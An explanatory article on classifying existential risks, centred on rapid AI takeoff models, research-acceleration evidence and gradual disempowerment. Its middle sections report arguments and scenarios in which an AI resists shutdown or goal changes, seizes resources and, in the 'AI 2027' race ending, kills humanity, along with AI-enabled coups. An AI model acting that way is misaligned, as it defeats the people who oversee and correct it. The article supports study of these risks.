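# Rapid AI takeoff in classifications of existential catastrophe

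## What an existential catastrophe is and how pathways are compared

An existential catastrophe is an event or process that ends humanity or permanently and drastically curtails its potential. An existential risk is a risk of such a catastrophe. Researchers study threats including nuclear war, asteroid impacts, pandemics, climate change and artificial intelligence (AI), and since the early 2000s they have proposed several schemes for classifying them. These schemes sort either final outcomes or pathways, which are the causal routes from a trigger to an outcome. One pathway is a rapid AI takeoff, in which AI passes from roughly human ability to far beyond it too quickly for governments and other institutions to respond. Its place in a scheme depends on whether the scheme sorts by how the catastrophe ends, where it comes from, which defences it gets through, or how advanced AI has become when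 it happens.

### Existential and global catastrophic risks

In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) defined an existential risk as one that threatens to "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Most later work starts from this definition, but philosophers still dispute how to make it precise. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) surveys the alternatives.

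Bostrom arrived at the definition by classifying risks by scope and intensity, leaving aside a third dimension, probability. Scope is the size of the group at risk: one person, a local population or the whole world. Intensity is how badly the harm affects each member, and is either endurable or terminal. A stolen car is personal and endurable, a fatal crash is personal and terminal, and a genocide is local and terminal. Existential risks are both global and terminal, one of six possible combinations. "Terminal" covers crippling harm as well as death, and Bostrom's examples for a single person include a lifetime prison sentence. A catastrophe can therefore be existential even if most people survive, provided that it permanently closes off their future.

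A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very great harm worldwide from which humanity might still recover. Some definitions quantify that harm. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025), a review for the United Nations disaster-risk office, cites a loss of at least 10% and up to 25% of the world's population. It treats existential risks as the extreme subset of global catastrophic risks, distinguished by the lack of any recovery. A world war fought with conventional weapons would be a global catastrophe, but Bostrom classes it as endurable because humanity could eventually rebuild. An asteroid several kilometres across that killed everyone would be an existential catastrophe.

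Risk in these definitions depends on what people know at the time. Before the first atomic bomb test, some of those involved worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have done so, but Bostrom still counts the test as the first human-made existential risk because nobody could rule out that outcome at the time. This matters when comparing pathways because geologists and astronomers can estimate how often large eruptions and impacts occur from the traces of past ones, but there is no record of past AI takeoffs to count.

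### Five pathways

In a rapid AI takeoff, AI systems take over the work of improving AI and reach superintelligence before institutions can react. A superintelligence far exceeds the best humans at practically all cognitive work. If it is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its makers did not intend, it may have the power to kill everyone or to exclude humans from decisions about their own future.

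Gradual loss of control to AI can happen without such a jump. Companies, governments and individuals hand economic, cultural and political roles to AI one after another, each for reasons that seem sound at the time, until people no longer have enough influence to take them back.

An upload is a computer emulation of a particular person's brain that preserves their mental functions. In the takeover Bostrom describes, one upload makes itself smarter, uses the gain to make itself smarter again, and gets so far ahead of everyone else that it can impose its preferences on the world.

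An engineered pandemic begins when a pathogen that people have built or altered escapes from a laboratory, or when a government, group or individual releases it on purpose. The worst version combines high mortality with long latency, so carriers spread the disease widely before anyone notices.

Natural hazards are those that originate outside human control. *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) gives as examples the impact of a ten-kilometre object and a volcanic eruption that throws out 1,000 cubic kilometres of ash and rock, both of which have threatened humanity for as long as it has existed.

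### Takeoff and its speeds

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. The mechanism that people usually have in mind is recursive self-improvement: AI improves the AI that does the next round of improving. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* puts this in a simple formula, which *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, sets out:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

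Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter. Recalcitrance is how much effort a given improvement takes. Early on, nearly all the effort comes from human researchers. Bostrom uses the term "crossover" for the point when most of the effort starts to come from the system itself. After that, every gain in intelligence also adds to the effort behind the next gain.

The reading-group summary illustrates how far an ordinary technology company is from the crossover. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster, and its own staff spend about 0.5% of their working hours on searches. The company then saves 0.05% of its working time, and its next improvement arrives about 1.0005 times as quickly. This feedback loop is far too weak to notice. Past the crossover, the loop would dominate, and the outcome would depend on recalcitrance. If effort grows in proportion to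 intelligence while recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, the two cancel and growth is linear. If recalcitrance rises faster than that, growth slows even though the system is doing its own research.

Bostrom distinguishes three speeds by the time the passage takes:

| Takeoff | From human-level AI to superintelligence |
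|---|---|
| Slow | Decades or longer |
| Moderate | Months or years |
| Fast | Minutes, hours or days |

The bands leave a gap between "fast" and "moderate", into which a takeoff of three weeks would fall, and some people expect something close to this. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), describes the rapid position as the view that automated AI research could compress years of progress into months or weeks, and places it under "fast" or "moderate". For the study of catastrophes, it is more useful to define a rapid takeoff by its effect, as one too quick for institutions to respond to. This definition includes every fast takeoff and at least the shorter moderate ones, since few legislatures could pass and enforce a new law within a few months, let alone agree on a treaty. Forethought's *Preparing for the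 Intelligence Explosion* similarly predicts that decisions would have to be made much faster than institutions were designed to make them, with little time for extended deliberation or trial and error.

Sarma and colleagues also describe a rival measure of speed, proposed by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, that is based on economic growth instead of the machine's capabilities. On his definition, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff in this sense would bring faster growth than any in history. The two measures can give different results. If an AI company kept its best systems for internal research, capabilities might advance rapidly while the economic statistics looked ordinary, and people outside the company would see very little until it released something. Researchers still disagree about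 how fast a takeoff would be.

### What a classification is for

A classification scheme is a set of classes into which pathways or outcomes go, and people build such schemes for at least three reasons.

Avin and colleagues want to find risks that nobody has thought of. Bostrom includes an entry for "something unforeseen" in each of his lists, which is honest but gives researchers nowhere to start. Avin and colleagues instead list the critical systems that keep people alive, from the body's own organs to the food supply, and pair each one with the mechanisms by which a failure could spread around the world, such as air currents, self-replicating organisms or computer networks. Known scenarios fit some of these combinations, and researchers can search the rest for new ones. They concede that even a complete search could miss some risks. It would also not reveal a danger that works through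 a system missing from the list.

A good scheme also prevents double counting. One way to estimate humanity's chances, which Bostrom calls the direct method, is to give each kind of disaster a probability, add these up and subtract the total from one. The sum is only right if no disaster appears in it twice. Take some invented numbers. An analyst puts the chance of a catastrophic nuclear war at 3% and the chance of a catastrophic global famine at 4%, and half of that 4% consists of famines that a nuclear war would cause. Simple addition gives 7%. The true figure is 5%, because for any two events A and B

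P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

and the overlap here is 2%. Lists that mix causes (nuclear war) with consequences (famine) invite this mistake.

The third reason is to choose defences, and the most useful grouping depends on the kind of defence. An asteroid impact, a supervolcanic eruption and a nuclear war have very different causes, but all three can fill the sky with dust or soot, block sunlight and ruin harvests for years. Avin and colleagues therefore suggest considering them together when planning food supplies, because a method of producing food without sunlight would help after any of them. The same grouping doesn't help with prevention, because each disaster requires different measures. Deflecting asteroids, for example, does nothing to prevent a nuclear war.

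The viruses behind a natural and an engineered pandemic might attack the same organs and spread on the same flights, so a hospital would class them together. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020) point out in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* that different policies may still be best for reducing the risk from each. For instance, restricting access to dangerous information could hinder a malicious group but would not stop a virus from jumping from an animal to a farmer.

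### Five measures for comparing pathways

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues divide an extinction into three phases, which are its origin, its growth to global scale, and an endgame in which it either reaches everyone or fails to. Five measures describe much the same progression and apply to AI and uploads as well as to rocks and viruses.

Warning time before the trigger is the interval between the first sign that a particular catastrophe is coming and the event that sets it off. General knowledge that such a catastrophe is possible does not count as a sign. Astronomers who have tracked an asteroid's orbit may have years of warning, and Bostrom thought that with enough notice, a rocket carrying a nuclear bomb would have a good chance of diverting the asteroid. A small group building a virus in secret may give no warning. For AI, the warning time depends partly on who is looking. According to Sarma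 and colleagues, the most informative evidence of how much AI is speeding up AI research is in the internal records of the companies doing that research.

The time a catastrophe takes to go from its trigger to global scale determines whether anyone can respond once it is under way. Some disasters are already enormous when people first have a chance to react, while others start small and grow, in a few large steps or many modest ones. The length of this period depends on which event counts as the trigger. For a takeoff, one could measure from when AI reaches human level, or only from when a superintelligent system first acts against people. The second choice would make the same history look much more sudden. A gradual loss of control probably has no single event that counts as the trigger.

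The driver of the harm may be a physical process, a replicating organism, the ordinary incentives of firms and states, or an agent with a plan. The practical difference is whether the driver adjusts to countermeasures. Dust does not adjust to a greenhouse built to protect against it. A virus can evolve around a vaccine, though without foresight. A hostile superintelligence or upload could anticipate a defence and act first, so a safeguard that works well against the other drivers may offer little protection against it.

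The point of no return is the moment after which no available action can prevent the existential outcome. Visible damage can come before or after it. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, evolutionary competition gradually wears away the things people value, perhaps over a very long time, but early choices could commit civilisation to that course. The only feasible remedy might be to prevent the process from starting. In a pandemic, by contrast, most of the world's population could die and civilisation could still avoid the existential outcome if enough survivors remained to rebuild.

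The last measure is what could survive or recover. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that killing everyone would be difficult because people live scattered across the planet, some go months without outside contact, and some have several years' worth of stored food. Even if people survived, they might not be able to rebuild. Bostrom raises the possibility that a collapsed civilisation could not recover because earlier generations had used up the most accessible coal, oil and minerals, although surviving records of past technology would help. Recovery also requires the cause of the disaster to go away or weaken, as dust and epidemics do. A superintelligence or an upload that had taken power would still be there, and could prevent the survivors from ever regaining control.

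## Rapid AI takeoff

A catastrophe of this kind requires four steps. First, AI takes over the research that improves AI. Second, the resulting gains speed up that research. Third, one system, or the group that controls it, gains a large enough lead to dominate everyone else. Fourth, that system or group uses its lead destructively because of its goals. Critics dispute every step, and until 2026 both sides relied almost entirely on arguments and models.

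### The intelligence explosion

The British mathematician I. J. Good made the basic argument for rapid AI takeoff in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could outdo any person at every intellectual task. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so this one could "design even better machines; there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". "Unquestionably" was too strong, because Good gave a reason to expect ever better machines but not to expect them quickly. If each machine were only slightly better than the last and took longer to design, the improvements could continue forever without amounting to an explosion.

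In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compared self-improving AI to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron that split a uranium atom released more neutrons, which could split more atoms. The reaction died away as long as each generation of neutrons was smaller than the last, but once each generation was just 0.06% larger, the reaction doubled in strength about every two minutes. A self-reinforcing process can therefore stay just below a threshold for a long time, appearing harmless, and then grow out of control after one more small addition. One possibility Yudkowsky considered was that AI past such a threshold would reach superintelligence "on a timescale of weeks or less". *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) treats both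 men's statements as canonical, then disputes the speed they assume.

Forecasters now replace Good's single machine with a series of milestones, defined by what an AI company would be willing to give up. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an "automated coder" as AI that a company would lay off all its human software engineers to keep using for writing software. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places a later milestone, the "superhuman AI researcher", roughly at the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Such a system only has to be good at machine learning for the feedback to begin, and might be mediocre at surgery or diplomacy.

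### A model of the feedback

Economists who study how research produces new ideas use an equation that also fits this case:

dA/dt = k × A^φ × R^λ

A is the quality of AI software, or how much capability developers can get from a given amount of computing power. R is research effort, and k is a constant that sets the units. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra progress comes from extra effort. It is usually below 1 because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent φ (phi) measures how the progress already made affects the next improvement. If φ is 1, steady effort produces steady percentage gains. If φ is below 1, the same effort produces smaller and smaller percentage gains as the easy ideas run out, which Bostrom calls rising recalcitrance.

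Past Bostrom's crossover, R no longer depends mainly on how fast companies can hire. It depends on A, because better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or better ones. In the simplest case R is proportional to A, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = k × A^(φ + λ)

Everything then depends on whether φ + λ is above or below 1. Each doubling of A takes 2^(1 − φ − λ) times as long as the doubling before it. Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months:

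| φ + λ | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for a thousandfold improvement (ten doublings) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.15 times as long | About 20 years |
| 1 | The same | 10 years |
| 1.5 | 0.71 times as long | About 40 months |

When the sum is 1.5, the doublings take 12 months, 8.5 months, 6 months, 4.2 months and so on. These times form a geometric series, and its total is finite:

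12 / (1 − 0.707) ≈ 41 months

In the equation, software quality becomes infinite at month 41. Real software can't become infinitely good, so some limit that the equation omits must take effect before then. The software takes half of the 41 months to become four times as good as at the start, and someone watching at that stage would see quick but not alarming progress. Over the next 19 months, it improves a further 250-fold.

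Nobody knows the value of φ + λ. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought use the ratio λ / (1 − φ), which is above 1 when φ is below 1 and φ + λ is above 1. They consider values from 0.4 to 3.6, with a central value of 1.2, so their range includes futures in which progress slows down as well as futures in which it explodes. Assuming also that there is a limit to how good software can get, they estimate a chance of about 60% that a software explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about 20% that it would compress more than ten years into the same period. These estimates are partly judgements, and a small change in the central ratio would change them considerably.

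### Limits from computing power and experiments

The most questionable assumption is that research effort rises in step with software quality. AI researchers have to test their ideas, which takes computing power. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI used most of its 2024 research computing power for experiments and other work rather than for the final training of released models. A thousand extra AI researchers sharing the same chips would spend much of their time waiting to run experiments.

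How much this matters depends on how well thinking can substitute for computing. If it substitutes well, researchers could get the same answer from fewer or smaller experiments, but if it doesn't, adding researchers would soon help very little. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025), using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their basic model indicated good substitution, but the same data indicated poor substitution once they accounted for experiments near the frontier having to grow along with the largest models. Data on four companies over ten years are too limited to decide between the two results, and they come from before AI did much of the research.

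More chips would relieve the shortage of computing power, but more slowly. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves AI software, designs better chips, and helps build more chips. New chips have to be made in factories, and new factories take years to build. If the software loop stalled for lack of computing power, growth could continue through the other two, at closer to an industrial pace.

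Luuk is concerned with what comes after superintelligence, when an AI wants to do something new in the physical world. Luuk breaks a fast catastrophe into six conditions:

1. A superintelligent agent exists.
2. It either already has the knowledge it needs to cause a catastrophe or lacks it.
3. If it lacks that knowledge, it acquires it quickly.
4. It quickly turns the knowledge into control over something that could cause a catastrophe.
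5. The knowledge and control together are enough to make it capable of causing one.
6. The agent, or someone using it, quickly misuses that capability.

"Quickly" here means within minutes to a couple of weeks. Luuk thinks the third condition usually fails. An AI that needs a new material or organism must run experiments to find out which of its ideas work, and it can't speed up the chemical reactions and cell cultures involved. One of Luuk's examples is the Higgs boson, which physicists predicted in 1964 but detected only in 2012.

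To estimate how far intelligence could make up for this, Luuk models an agent choosing which hypothesis to test next. With probability β it picks the best one available, and otherwise it picks at random. If a fraction r of the hypotheses would lead to progress, the chance that a given test is productive is

β + (1 − β) × r

Suppose an ordinary agent has β = 0.1 and a superintelligent one has β = 0.9. If half the hypotheses are productive, their chances of success are 0.55 and 0.95, so the superintelligent agent is only 1.7 times as fast. If one in ten is productive, it is 4.8 times as fast. As productive hypotheses become very rare, the advantage approaches a maximum of nine (0.9 / 0.1). In Luuk's simulations, this advantage ranged from 1.8 to 8.9.

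The ceiling of nine comes from choosing 0.1 as the ordinary agent's starting value. A value of 0.001 would have given a ceiling of 900. The formula also assumes that both agents run the same experiments at the same cost, although a brilliant experimenter might design a cheaper test or run a thousand tests in parallel. Luuk presents the simulations as an illustration and acknowledges that they leave out much of how discovery works, including the reuse of earlier results.

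The simulated gap between digital and physical work holds up better. An agent that always chose the best available hypothesis needed 9.4 units of time to finish in a digital setting and 902 in a physical one, roughly 95 times as long. The size of the gap mostly reflects Luuk's assumption that each physical test takes 100 times as long as a digital one, but the simulation does show that even perfect choices leave nearly all of the delay in place. Compulsory approvals also slow a superintelligent agent disproportionately, because it wastes little time elsewhere. In the digital setting, ten approvals cut its advantage over the ordinary agent from 8.6 to 2.8.

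This argument counts strongly against an AI developing a new physical technology within days. It is weaker against a takeoff that is just too fast for institutions to respond to, because Luuk expects important breakthroughs to take months to years, and a takeoff over months could be that fast. Luuk also accepts that purely digital work can avoid this delay. Research on AI software is mostly digital, so an AI might become superintelligent quickly but need much longer to build anything, unless existing machines, weapons or knowledge already gave it what it needed.

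### Gaining a decisive lead

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one actor to dominate all others. Today's leading AI companies are only months apart, but that gap in time can become a much larger gap in ability if growth is faster than exponential. If two companies follow the 41-month curve above, with one starting three months after the other, the leader's software is about 16% better than its rival's when the rival starts. By the time the leader's software has improved a thousandfold, the rival's has improved about 90-fold, so the leader is 11 times ahead. Under exponential growth with a 12-month doubling time, a three-month lead would remain a 19% advantage.

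This assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, expects breakthroughs to spread quickly through the industry, so that no single actor keeps a decisive advantage. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to identify the premises behind statements about AI risk on a popular podcast, and compared LeCun's premises with those of Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks people could never control superintelligence permanently. Both men regard human extinction as unacceptable, and they agree on what AI can currently do. They disagree about how fast capability will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. Yampolskiy thinks there would be no second chance after an existential failure, while LeCun expects a long contest of measures and countermeasures, in which each person's AI assistant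 blocks attempts at manipulation much as a spam filter blocks junk mail.

LeCun's expectation fits how AI companies have behaved so far, releasing products every few months and hiring each other's researchers. It fits less well if a company keeps its best system for its own research, though the technology could still spread through theft. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trained a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the training recipe, and perhaps the model itself. That would narrow the lead but also leave two governments racing with systems that neither knew how to control.

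### From a lead to a catastrophe

The usual explanation for why an AI would use such a lead against people is that doing so would help it achieve its goal, even if it neither hated them nor wanted power for its own sake. Suppose that an AI's only goal is to prove as many theorems as possible. It has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it could then prove no more theorems. It also has a reason to acquire more computers, along with the electricity and money to run them, because they would let it prove more. And it has a reason to stop people from changing its goal, because a future version with a different goal would prove fewer. The same reasoning works if the goal is to cure a disease or to maximise a company's profits. Steve Omohundro described these "basic AI drives" in 2008, and Bostrom later used the term "instrumental convergence" for the idea that very different final goals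 favour many of the same intermediate ones. Bostrom's list of intermediate goals includes advanced manufacturing technology, which, like money, is useful for many final goals. People are an obstacle to such plans because they control the off switch and occupy land and resources that the AI could use.

The main objection is that a goal being useful for many purposes does not mean that an AI will pursue it, let alone without limit. The argument works best for an agent that cares only about the long-run state of the world. An AI that wants to finish a report by Friday, using methods its user would accept, gains little from seizing extra resources. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to ask what rational agents would tend to choose if their desires were picked at random. He found that they would tend to preserve their present desires, leave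 less to chance and keep more options open. He did not find the other tendencies on Bostrom's list, such as a general drive to acquire resources, and concluded that the argument only weakly supports a prediction of catastrophe.

Companies don't pick their AI systems' goals at random. They train AI to behave acceptably, but they also train it to persist with long tasks and get round obstacles, which rewards some of the behaviour that Omohundro worried about. The convergence argument is therefore more persuasive as an account of what a misaligned superintelligence would do than as evidence that one is likely.

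Self-preservation could slow a takeoff. The legal scholar Peter Salib argued in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2023) that an AI considering building a more capable successor would face the same problem people face now, because the successor might not share its goals and might dispose of it. An AI that had not solved alignment might therefore refuse to build one. The argument is less reassuring if the improvement comes from thousands of narrower systems that follow their company's instructions, or if the AI can solve alignment where its makers could not.

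A rapid takeoff could also be catastrophic without misaligned goals, because a system that does exactly what it is told would give a decisive advantage to whoever gives the orders. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, examines this risk. Would-be dictators have always needed soldiers, officials and engineers, any of whom might refuse. If AI could do those jobs, a head of state or a company's executives could seize power without them. The paper also raises the concern that someone could build a secret loyalty into a system that governments and armies then adopt. Most people would survive such a takeover, but it could still be existential if the new rulers used the same technology to make their power permanent.

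### The evidence so far

*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues in April 2025, is the best-known account of how these steps might fit together. In it, a fictional American company automates its coding and then its research, and goes from full coding automation to superintelligence during 2027. The story then has two endings. In the "race" ending, the company and the US government continue with a misaligned system because they fear losing to China. The AI makes itself useful, acquires factories and robots with their approval, and kills humanity with biological weapons in 2030. In the "slowdown" ending, the company pauses and builds a system it can control, which leaves a small committee with enormous power. The scenario's authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for human-level AI to arrive, although each thought it more likely than not to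 arrive later.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75%. At 65%, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Their forecasts nevertheless moved earlier. By April 2026 Kokotajlo had moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and in August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) made another small shift to earlier dates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

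A much larger change followed in November, after the evaluation group METR reported on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct evidence yet on the first step of the argument. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks studying the company's data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one depending on the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included.

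Outsiders can't check much of this. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the redactions cover the analysis of bottlenecks, which is awkward because one of METR's most important conclusions is that it saw no clear obstacle to further acceleration. Mowshowitz also observes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's released models could still believe in one sudden jump followed by progress at the old rate. The unreleased models make that reading hard to sustain. In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold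 for automated research.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why a doubling in overall progress implies a much larger effect on researchers. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study. Progress comes from better software and from more computing power for training. If each normally contributes half, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total. Software research itself depends on both labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and the computing power stays the same, tripling the rate of software progress takes about 3², or nine, times as much labour. Allowing for the easy ideas that faster research has already used up, Cotra estimates that labour has sped up by a factor of about ten. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelve. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because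 Cotra's figure is very uncertain and people are poor judges of their own productivity.

The calculation also depends on computing power for experiments having kept to its old course. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that it probably has not, because a company whose researchers had become several times as productive would have every reason to buy them more of it. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training as the explanation, but that is separate from the power used to test ideas. Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

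labour^0.55 × research computing power^0.45

With the same computing power, tripling progress takes about 7.4 times as much labour. If computing power also triples, three times as much labour is enough. In that case, Tadepalli estimates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. This affects how fast the feedback loop can run, because self-improving software can compound its gains within weeks, while a company that needs more chips has to wait for them.

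METR's report was the largest single influence on the November forecast by Lifland and colleagues, who wrote "AI 2027". They take it to mean that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as in their scenario and was about five months ahead of it. Less than three months earlier, this had less than a 4% chance even in their most aggressive model. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down, and they give a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Their methods produce central dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. They published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors. Because their forecast relies on METR's report, it doesn't independently confirm METR's finding, and both would need correcting if Tadepalli is right about computing power.

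Models look less capable in tests of whole jobs. Epoch AI gave leading models tasks from its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results as it would an employee's. In October 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the best models scored 65% on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the staff standard on any task. The best, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, averaged about 82%. On research tasks the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

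Epoch AI's results are compatible with METR's, since an assistant can make a researcher far faster without being able to replace one. But the difference between speeding up researchers and replacing them matters to the growth model. If people must still do a tenth of the work at their old speed, research can go at most ten times as fast, however good AI becomes at the rest. Better software can speed research up beyond that limit only when people no longer have to do that tenth, which may well include judging which results matter.

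### Takeoff on the five measures

Warning time depends on what counts as a sign of takeoff. If the acceleration at Anthropic is the start of one, the forecasts by Lifland and colleagues imply about three months to a year and a half of warning, counted from November 2026, before AI can do the research alone. People outside the leading companies might get much less warning.

"AI 2027" puts superintelligence within about a year of the full automation of coding. Yudkowsky counted from the threshold of runaway self-improvement and allowed for weeks or less. Reaching global scale could take longer. Luuk would add months or years wherever the AI needed new physical technology, and in "AI 2027" more than two years pass between superintelligence and the attack. LeCun would not expect a rapid jump to superintelligence.

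In a rapid AI takeoff, competition between companies and governments drives events at first, as it does in a gradual loss of control to AI. After the takeoff, the driver is an agent with a plan, either the AI or the people who command it.

The point of no return probably comes before any visible damage. In the race ending of "AI 2027", it passes while the economy is booming and the AI appears cooperative. In Yudkowsky's scenario, it would come within weeks of the threshold, while Luuk's argument implies that it would not come until the AI had gained control of something dangerous. In LeCun's view, there may be no such point, because people would correct each failure before the next.

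People left alive by a misaligned superintelligence would have little chance of recovery while it stayed in power. After a human-led takeover, people's prospects would depend on whether the regime could outlast its founders. Dictatorships have often fallen when a ruler died or an army changed sides, but an army of obedient machines might stay loyal and keep the regime in power after its founders died.

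## Gradual loss of human control to AI

Humans could also lose control to AI gradually, without a jump in capability or a system that seizes power. A slow loss would give people years to notice and respond, which a rapid takeoff would not. But it may never produce an event alarming enough to make them act, and the longer it continues, the less power they may have to do so. Kasirzadeh describes a version in which AI weakens society until it collapses, while Kulveit and colleagues describe one in which society keeps running but stops serving people.

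### The decisive and accumulative hypotheses

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, contrasts two hypotheses about how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. On the decisive hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event kills everyone or causes a decline from which humanity can't recover. On the accumulative hypothesis, smaller harms from AI build up and weaken society until a shock it could once have absorbed causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this build-up to greenhouse gas emissions, which are individually minor but can do lasting damage in total.

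A misaligned superintelligence would spread harm from a single source with access to almost every system people rely on, and each resource it gained would help it gain more. In the accumulative case, harm spreads from many unrelated AI systems that each damage a few parts of society, and damage to one part makes the others more fragile. For example, a government that voters no longer believe will find it harder to calm a bank run.

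Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040, "the perfect storm MISTER", named after its five groups of harms: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. By 2040 personalised propaganda and deepfakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals have hijacked household devices and use them to attack power grids, while small private laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Democracies have adopted mass surveillance, and people censor themselves because they assume someone is watching. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Then the collapse begins:

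1. An AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once.
2. The blackouts disrupt essential services, and financial markets that AI had already destabilised crash.
3. Protests and riots break out, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order.
4. Errors in AI systems that used to be minor get worse under the strain, and the failures spread to healthcare and communications.
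5. Governments preoccupied with crises at home can't coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

The build-up is slow, but the collapse has a definite trigger and moves quickly once the grids fail. The scenario's weakest claim is that the collapse could be permanent. Civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and that COVID-19 showed how fast a local crisis can become a global one. This explains how a collapse could spread but not why it would last, and the world recovered from the pandemic. A long blackout would also shut down the data centres running the AI systems that had caused much of the harm. The scenario is therefore more convincing as a global catastrophe than as an existential one, and Kasirzadeh allows for a weaker reading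 of the hypothesis along these lines.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a loss of control that could happen without anything breaking down. They argue that institutions serve people partly because institutions depend on them. Companies need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture needs people to create it and pass it on. This dependence gives people influence beyond their votes and spending, and it weakens each time AI takes over a role.

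In the economy, a company that waits a day for a manager to approve each decision will lose business to one whose AI decides in a second. People lose their wages and then their say in what the economy produces. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people direct 90% of all spending and AI systems direct 10%. If human spending grows by 3% a year and AI spending by 15%, after 30 years people are 2.4 times as rich but direct only 25% of spending. Their disempowerment is relative, and many might not mind. It becomes absolute if AI-run businesses can outbid them for land and energy, so that they struggle to afford food and housing.

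AI could produce most of what people read, watch and listen to, and many people might have AI companions. Until now, ideas that ruined the people who held them have tended to die out, because a group that stopped working or raising children could not spread its beliefs for long. AI could keep spreading such ideas even if the people who held them fared badly.

Governments have often had to grant rights to people whose work and taxes they needed. If AI supplied the revenue, ran the administration and policed the streets, a government could ignore its citizens with fewer consequences for itself. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares such a government to one that lives on oil revenue and so has little incentive to look after its people. Norway is an exception, since it has earned a great deal from oil and remains a democracy, but it was already a stable democracy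 when it found oil. This is consistent with the paper's main recommendation to pass taxes on AI early, before governments lose their incentive to do so.

These changes can reinforce one another. Businesses that profit from AI can pay for lobbying, a culture that admires AI makes handing over more decisions seem sensible, and new laws can then remove the requirement for a human to approve those decisions. Competition between people is enough to keep the process going, even if no AI seeks power or coordinates with other AIs. A slow ending of this kind fits Bostrom's earlier category of "whimpers".

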